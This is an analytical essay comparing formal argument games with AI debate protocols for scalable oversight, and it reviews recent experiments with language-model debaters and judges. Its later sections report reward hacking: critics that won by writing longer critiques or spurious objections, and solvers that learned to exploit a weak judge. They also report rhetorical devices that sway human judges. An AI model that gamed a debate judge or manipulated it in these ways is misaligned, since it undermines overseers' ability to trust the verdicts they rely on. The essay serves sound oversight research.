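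The result means that a correct verdict does not determine which true things the judge will hear. It does not imply that honest debaters lose or that the judge reaches the wrong verdict. Holland and colleagues propose letting OPP also challenge a steady bias across many rounds, which makes smaller shifts detectable but gives the judge more to check.

Argument games give PRO a similar choice. In the running example, PRO can prove d by citing either a or b. Both proofs are valid, but a listener who hears only one proof learns only one side of the conflict between a and b.

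### The rules side by side

The theory of AI debate grew out of complexity theory. Brown-Cohen and colleagues trace it to 1981 work by Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer, and cite nothing on argument games. But the rules of AI debate and argument games are similar enough to compare directly.

| | Argument games | Debate along one path | Recursive debate | Doubly-efficient debate, with cross-examination | Prover-estimator debate |
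|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening claim | An argument is acceptable | Each debater's answer to a question | An answer, split into subclaims | An answer with every step written out | An answer, to which OPP gives a probability |
| Burdens | PRO must answer every permitted attack | Each debater must convince the judge | PRO must support its claim, and OPP must find a false subclaim | PRO must get every step right, and OPP must find a wrong one | PRO must find an error in OPP's probabilities |
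| Legal moves | Attacks recorded in the framework or built from given rules | Any short statement | PRO splits a claim, OPP picks a subclaim | PRO writes the steps, OPP names one | PRO splits a claim and picks a subclaim, OPP estimates |
| Repetition | The rules ban it for one player or the other, depending on the semantics | No ban, but a limit on length | Not an issue if subclaims keep getting simpler | Not an issue | Not an issue, since the number of rounds is fixed |
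| Backtracking | Usually allowed | Changing one's answer loses | None | None | None |
| Stopping | A player has no legal move | Resignation or the length limit | A subclaim the judge can check | OPP names a step or accepts them all | The last round |
| Settling a leaf | Nobody can legally attack it | The judge decides | The judge decides | The judge checks the step | The judge decides, and the players compare this with OPP's estimate |
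| What a win shows | Acceptability, if PRO has covered every permitted attack | Evidence for the answer, if the loser played well | The same, if OPP could have found a false subclaim | The answer is right, if OPP checked every step | Little in a single debate, since the guarantee concerns averages |

### Every challenge and some reply

A winning strategy in an argument game gives PRO some reply to every attack by OPP, and the formula for perfect play in a debate alternates between "every" and "some" in the same way. Some tests from argumentation can become very short debates. To show that an argument belongs to some preferred extension, PRO names an admissible set that contains it, and the judge checks the set. To test whether the argument belongs to every preferred extension, Modgil and Caminada's lemma on compatible sets gives a debate of two moves, in which OPP names an admissible set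 and PRO answers with a compatible admissible set that contains the argument.

PRO's win in the two-move debate shows only that it had an answer to the set OPP named. If OPP overlooked a better set, the judge would never know. Dunne and Bench-Capon showed that proving an argument belongs to *no* preferred extension can take exponentially many moves. A debate on the same question could also end in two moves, because the player who thinks the argument is defensible names its best set and the other points out the flaw in it. The debate is short because nobody examines the remaining sets, all of which an argument game would have to rule out.

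### Two ways of pruning

A legal-move rule prunes the tree before play begins, and a theorem guarantees that the pruned branches do not affect the result. A winning strategy then omits some of PRO's replies but includes all of OPP's legal attacks.

An AI debate also omits OPP's alternatives. In recursive debate, each choice by OPP removes all the other subclaims, and nothing in the rules ensures that they are true. The assumption that OPP would have picked a false subclaim if there were one justifies leaving them out. Doubly-efficient debate supports this assumption better by letting OPP see every step before it chooses. In prover-estimator debate, OPP does not have to locate the flaw, but it still has to estimate well.

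Disputing one subclaim also resembles attacking one assumption in a dispute derivation, because in both cases an argument fails as soon as one of its necessary parts does. But in a dispute derivation, only PRO can choose which assumption to attack. PRO picks one in each of OPP's attacks and tries to defeat it, while OPP must try to attack every assumption PRO relies on. In recursive debate, OPP picks one part to dispute and leaves the rest unchallenged.

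To attack an assumption, a player has to prove its contrary, but to dispute a subclaim, OPP only has to point to it, and PRO must then support it. OPP can therefore challenge a subclaim when it suspects a mistake but cannot yet demonstrate it. This also means that a challenge alone gives the judge no evidence about whether the subclaim is true.

### Support, the judge and the strength of the loser

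Dung's frameworks contain only attacks, but they can represent the support that makes up most of a claim tree. Suppose a claim needs two subclaims. For each one, we add an argument that the subclaim is false. The new argument attacks the claim, and the subclaim attacks the new argument. OPP then disputes a subclaim by choosing an attacker, as in the grounded game. A leaf that the judge accepts has no attackers, and one that the judge rejects has a single attacker that nobody can answer. The main claim belongs to the grounded extension exactly when every leaf is true.

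If we translate the tree with 2,048 leaves in this way and make one leaf false, PRO can win 2,047 disputes but loses one. As with h in the running example, PRO therefore has no winning strategy, and the argument game rejects the claim. But a single debate with a random challenger will almost certainly accept it.

The translation treats the judge's verdicts on the leaves as given, just as argument games treat recorded attacks. A leaf in a framework is settled because nobody can legally attack it, which anyone can verify, whereas a leaf in a debate is settled by a person who may be mistaken. A wrong verdict therefore does the same damage as a missing attack, and perfect play on either side does not repair it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow for judgements that vary at random, but leave open what debate can guarantee if human judges are consistently wrong about some questions.

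The Socratic game and the recursive debate differ more deeply in how much a win proves. In the Socratic game, one won discussion is a proof even if OPP plays badly, because OPP has to keep raising objections until none are left. Applied to the translated tree, that rule would make OPP object to every subclaim, including all 2,048 leaves. In the recursive debate, OPP disputes only eleven subclaims, which takes less work but relies on OPP knowing which eleven to choose.

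## What carries over when language models play

Two language models could also play an argument game directly. A program can easily enforce the rules, but models write sentences, so someone has to decide which sentences count as arguments, which attack which, and which repeat earlier ones.

Suppose PRO and OPP disagree about whether a library was closed last Monday. PRO argues that it was, because Ana says she found the door locked. OPP argues that it was open, because Ben says he borrowed a book there that day. The two arguments attack each other, as a and b do in the running example, and there is no further evidence.

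### Setting up the debate

A program should keep the record of the debate, because each debater would gain from a record that favours it. The program numbers every argument and notes who made it and what it attacks. *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework that automates part of this by extracting arguments, and the attacks and supports between them, from the raw text of a debate.

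The designer then decides how much PRO has to show. PRO loses the library debate under the grounded standard because it has only Ana's word against Ben's. It wins under the credulous standard, but so would a debater who claimed in another debate that the library was open. This is a question of fact, so Prakken's division between beliefs and actions favours the grounded standard. However, PRO then loses whenever the evidence is balanced, and only a second debate about the opposite claim can show whether the library was open. Many AI debates give each debater an answer to defend and make the judge choose one, so the judge cannot record a tie.

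The choice of standard also determines which player may not repeat arguments, which is PRO in the grounded game and OPP in the credulous game. Forbidding both players from repeating arguments gave the wrong verdict on c in the running example, so models should not be given that rule even though it keeps transcripts short.

If OPP may return to PRO's earlier claims, as in the Socratic game, a single debate can cover all of OPP's objections, but it takes longer and someone has to assess every objection. If OPP may attack only PRO's latest argument, each debate is shorter but covers only one branch. The Grounded Discussion Game is between the two, since OPP may return to earlier claims once it has settled PRO's latest one. Where the debaters can add new facts, Prakken's fairness condition requires that PRO can go back too.

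If the program works out concessions and retractions from the recorded attacks, OPP cannot keep an objection that PRO has refuted or drop a good one to be agreeable. Experimenters often restrict such moves instead. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, let a critic agree with the other debater at the start but not change sides later. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, told debaters to keep to an assigned position throughout, partly because both might otherwise end up arguing for the same one in different words. This keeps the two sides distinct, but the transcript no longer shows which points the debaters have settled.

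When players argue in free text, nobody can be sure that one has run out of legal moves, since OPP may miss an objection that exists. Play could end when several fresh copies of OPP have read the record and found nothing to add, though this takes extra computation. It could also end after a fixed number of turns. In a grounded game, a claim still in dispute at that limit should count as unproved, whoever spoke last. But if the debate is part of training, this rule may reward OPP for merely prolonging the dispute.

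### A paraphrase that changes the result

In the grounded game, PRO opens with Ana's statement and OPP answers with Ben's. PRO may not use Ana's statement again, so it has no legal move and loses. This is the right result because nothing shows which witness is mistaken.

Now suppose PRO replies that a visitor tried the entrance that day and could not get in, so Ben must have the date wrong. The visitor is Ana, whose word PRO's opening argument already relied on. The reply shares few words with that argument, so a program that compares wording accepts it as new. If OPP mistakes the visitor for a second witness and gives up, the reply stands unanswered. Under the usual labelling, the reply is then in, Ben's statement is out, and PRO's opening argument is in, so PRO wins on Ana's word alone.

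OPP could have prevented this by citing Ben again, because OPP may repeat arguments in the grounded game. Ben's statement contradicts the visitor's just as it contradicted Ana's. But PRO could then rephrase again, and a dispute that should have ended after two moves would go on until the turn limit.

The extra copy of Ana's argument makes the verdict wrong only when the record omits Ben's attack on the copy. If the record includes that attack, Ben's statement and the copy attack each other, so every argument has an attacker and the grounded extension is still empty. So the program can protect the verdict without recognising the paraphrase if it checks each new argument by PRO against everything OPP has already said, and then computes the grounded extension of the whole record. The number of checks grows with the record, and PRO can still use up the turns with paraphrases.

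To recognise the paraphrase, the program could compare the assumptions behind the arguments. In the terms of assumption-based argumentation, both of PRO's statements assume that Ana has the right day, so the second adds nothing. Comparing conclusions instead would wrongly exclude some new arguments. If the alarm log showed that nobody opened the door on Monday, PRO would have a new argument for the same conclusion, but the program would reject PRO's best evidence as a repetition.

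A change of wording can also affect models' answers. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, asked four models for their positions on 300 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, then asked again in different words. They discarded every question on which any model was inconsistent, which left 145. This is a reason to check whether models can recognise a paraphrase before relying on them to do so, although the study did not test that ability.

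### What each guarantee needs

The paraphrase breaks one of four conditions that a fixed framework meets automatically and a debate in free text does not.

| Condition | What depends on it | How a failure shows in the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| OPP raises every real attack | Soundness, because PRO could otherwise win with an argument that has an unanswered attacker | Often it doesn't, but a fresh copy of OPP may find an objection that nobody raised |
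| Every recorded attack is real | Soundness if PRO's attack is false, completeness if OPP's is | A reply misquotes its target, or both statements could be true |
| The record treats a restatement as the same argument | The guarantee that repetition bans end circular disputes | Two moves cite the same evidence in different words |
| The supply of arguments is finite | The guarantee that every dispute ends | New objections keep arriving until the turn limit |

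A missing attack is the hardest failure to see, as in games played by hand, because the other failures leave something in the text that a careful reader can find.

### A human proponent and a model opponent

*Elenchus* (Allen, 2026) describes a system that resembles the Socratic game, with a human expert as PRO and a language model as OPP. The expert asserts some statements and denies others, and the model looks for *tensions*, combinations of these assertions and denials that nobody could reasonably hold together. The expert can withdraw a statement, reword it, or contest the tension. If the expert withdraws or rewords a statement, the system records that the expert accepts the inference behind the tension. Tensions stay open until the expert deals with them, and a public log shows how each one arose.

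Allen tried this on a 350-word passage from PROV-O, a web standard for describing where data come from. The expert was a co-editor of the PROV family of specifications. The model extracted ten commitments from the passage and raised seven challenges. By the end, the expert held 19 commitments, had withdrawn one, and had left no tension unresolved. Six of the seven challenges matched design problems recorded in a separate history of the standard.

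Allen presents the case as an illustration, with no comparison to another method or a second expert. The expert already knew the standard well, so the result doesn't show that the model can find problems an expert has missed.

A false objection does Elenchus little harm, because the expert contests it and loses only a turn. Missed objections are more serious, and Allen concedes that both the expert and the model may overlook the resulting gaps. Nineteen commitments make 171 pairs to check, and a tension can involve three or more commitments. When no tension remains open, the expert has dealt with everything the model raised, but may not have answered every possible objection, as the winner of a Socratic game has.

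Elenchus also lets PRO decide whether OPP's attacks are real. This suits a tool for recording an expert's own views, but a debater rewarded for winning could contest every attack. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) gives the decision to a separate model that makes no arguments. For each challenge and rebuttal, this model rules the critique valid, the rebuttal valid, or the matter unresolved. A grounded game could count OPP's unresolved attacks and ignore PRO's, since PRO has the burden of proof.

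Ruling on one attack at a time is easier than judging a whole debate, but the errors add up. If an adjudicator rules correctly on each attack 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will rule correctly on all the attacks in a ten-attack debate only about 60% of the time.

### Verdicts computed from arguments that models write

In some systems, language models supply the arguments and attacks, and a program computes which arguments stand without playing a game. In *Rashomon Memory* (2026), several model-run perspectives propose answers to a query and attack one another's proposals. The program then computes the grounded extension. In one example, a risk management perspective attacks a financial planning perspective and no perspective attacks it in return, so only the risk management proposal stands. If all the perspectives attack one another, the extension is empty and the system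 presents the disagreement to the user. The paper acknowledges that it has not yet tested whether the model reliably follows its instructions.

*Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) measured what such methods add. One set of tests contained 2,186 yes-or-no questions about the outcomes of real debates and discussions, such as which side won over more of the audience. An earlier system, ArgLLM, has a model write arguments for and against an answer and then calculates the answer's strength on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper's own method, Qnt-Arg, has the model argue from the viewpoint of each speaker in the debate. It also starts from a second model's estimate of the answer, and it rates the quality of an argument separately from how it bears on its target.

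| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| ArgLLM | 64.6% |
| Qnt-Arg without the starting estimate or separate ratings | 72.4% |
| The language model, asked directly | 74.4% |
| The second model, asked directly | 77.0% |
| Full Qnt-Arg | 78.4% |

Arguing from the speakers' viewpoints seems to help, but without the other two features Qnt-Arg does worse than asking the model directly. The full method beats the second model's own answers by only 1.4 percentage points. The questions are also about who won, and a speaker can win over an audience with an argument that a good opponent would have refuted.

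Qnt-Arg always finishes because it fixes the number of arguments in advance. With four speakers and two levels of argument, the graph contains 13 statements, including the answer under test. But the calculation leaves out any real attack that doesn't fit into those 13.

Han and colleagues' other method, Qlt-Arg, uses grounded semantics to check facts. It treats each piece of retrieved evidence as an argument, and when two pieces contradict each other, the more credible one attacks the less credible one. A model then receives the evidence, the credibility scores and the grounded extension, and answers the question. On the fact-checking dataset CONFACT, with ten pieces of evidence per question, the model was right 78.2% of the time with the evidence alone and 80.3% with all three. With the evidence and the grounded extension but no credibility scores, accuracy fell to 76.7%.

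With ten pieces of evidence, the grounded extension contained every piece in 73% to 94% of cases, depending on the dataset, so the semantics usually excluded no evidence. The rule for contradictions also fits the library debate poorly. If Ana and Ben are equally credible, neither attacks the other, and the grounded extension includes both of their contradictory statements.

### Missing attacks and false ones

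Problems with known answers let us measure whether OPP's objections help. Elasky and colleagues had a strong model propose solutions to programming tasks and visual puzzles. A critic reviewed each solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. They compared this with *consultancy*, in which only the proposer argues. The critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairings of models and made no significant difference in the other two. In the three pairings that improved, the judge's rate of accepting wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points.

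The critic helped where it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and where the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. These roughly correspond to the first two conditions in the table. If OPP sees no more than the judge, it has little to add, and if the judge doesn't check an attack, it can accept a false one. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a general law.

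Further rounds of rebuttal also made no measurable difference. In an argument game, replies are essential because only a reply can show that an attack fails. But a judge who can test the code or the puzzle can find this out without a reply, so the result may not hold where the judge cannot check the attack.

Training rewards OPP for any objection that works, real or not. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions, with a weaker model as the judge. In early runs, the critiques grew longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured longer critiques. A ban on repetition would not have prevented this, since the critic could win with a single objection.

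Limits of up to 150 words on critiques solved the problem. The best accuracy with a critic was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% when the judge saw only the solution and 77.3% when training used the correct answers. More importantly, accuracy held up as training went on, whereas without a critic the solver learned to exploit the judge and accuracy declined. When Kenton and colleagues used an even weaker judge, an extra round of rebuttal made up for it, so replies can help in training even though they added nothing in Elasky and colleagues' tests. However, a word limit can cut short a real objection as well as a padded one.

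Kenton and colleagues also describe experiments by Wells and others in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious critiques. They attribute the difference partly to those experiments using easier problems, most of which the model could solve before training.

### Tests of the rules and tests of the judge

The experiments by Elasky and Kenton and their colleagues test rules of play by adding a critic, removing rebuttals or limiting rebuttal length. They do not vary who may repeat arguments or whether OPP may return to earlier claims. Other studies keep the rules fixed and test how easily a debate sways the judge.

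*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 369 people each read one of 68 debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In 64 of the debates, one side used a rhetorical device: a strong first impression, a logical fallacy, jargon or extra length. On average, the devices moved readers' choices 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Each device had an estimated effect of 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant by itself.

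This is good evidence that rhetoric can sway human judges, but not necessarily that debate fails in general. Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated debate only if the manipulation changed the verdict of at least one of six model judges and pushed none of them the other way, so ordinary debates may contain weaker manipulation. They also rewrote only the manipulated side's speeches, so the opponent could not point out the fallacy or object to the jargon, and the case for debate depends on such replies.

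Readers were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But speaking order was fixed within each of the four stories, so some of this difference may come from the stories themselves.

In the 2025 study by Carro and colleagues, the order of speaking had the opposite effect. Their four models debated the remaining 145 questions, and a fifth model judged. When the second speaker could answer the first in every round, the judge favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings. This finding does concern a rule of play. When the number of turns is fixed, the last argument may go unanswered only because no turns are left, which cannot happen in an argument game.

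The study mainly tested whether models argue better for what they believe. All four models won more often when they argued for the side they believed. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But another model, comparing single arguments outside the debates, rated the ones that went against the debater's belief as clearer and more relevant.

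The questions had no correct answers, so the study cannot show whether the attacks were real. It does suggest caution about assigning roles, because a model playing OPP may agree with the claim it has to attack. If it then argues less persuasively, PRO's win is weaker evidence for the claim.

The 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues partly address the worries about human judges. People chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technical subject, read a debate between two models, and chose again. About half began with a mistaken belief about the subject. The share of correct choices rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among people who questioned a single model arguing for one side, the share went from 51.3% to 48.8%, not a significant change.

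This is compatible with Liu and colleagues' result, because they compared manipulated debates with unmanipulated ones rather than with no debate. A debate can leave people better informed and still give an advantage to the side with the better rhetoric.

The reply does not extend to model judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 also fell, from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop was not statistically significant. Voting may help human judges. When Carro and colleagues combined several readers' verdicts by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Letting people discuss the debate before giving a final answer did not improve accuracy further.
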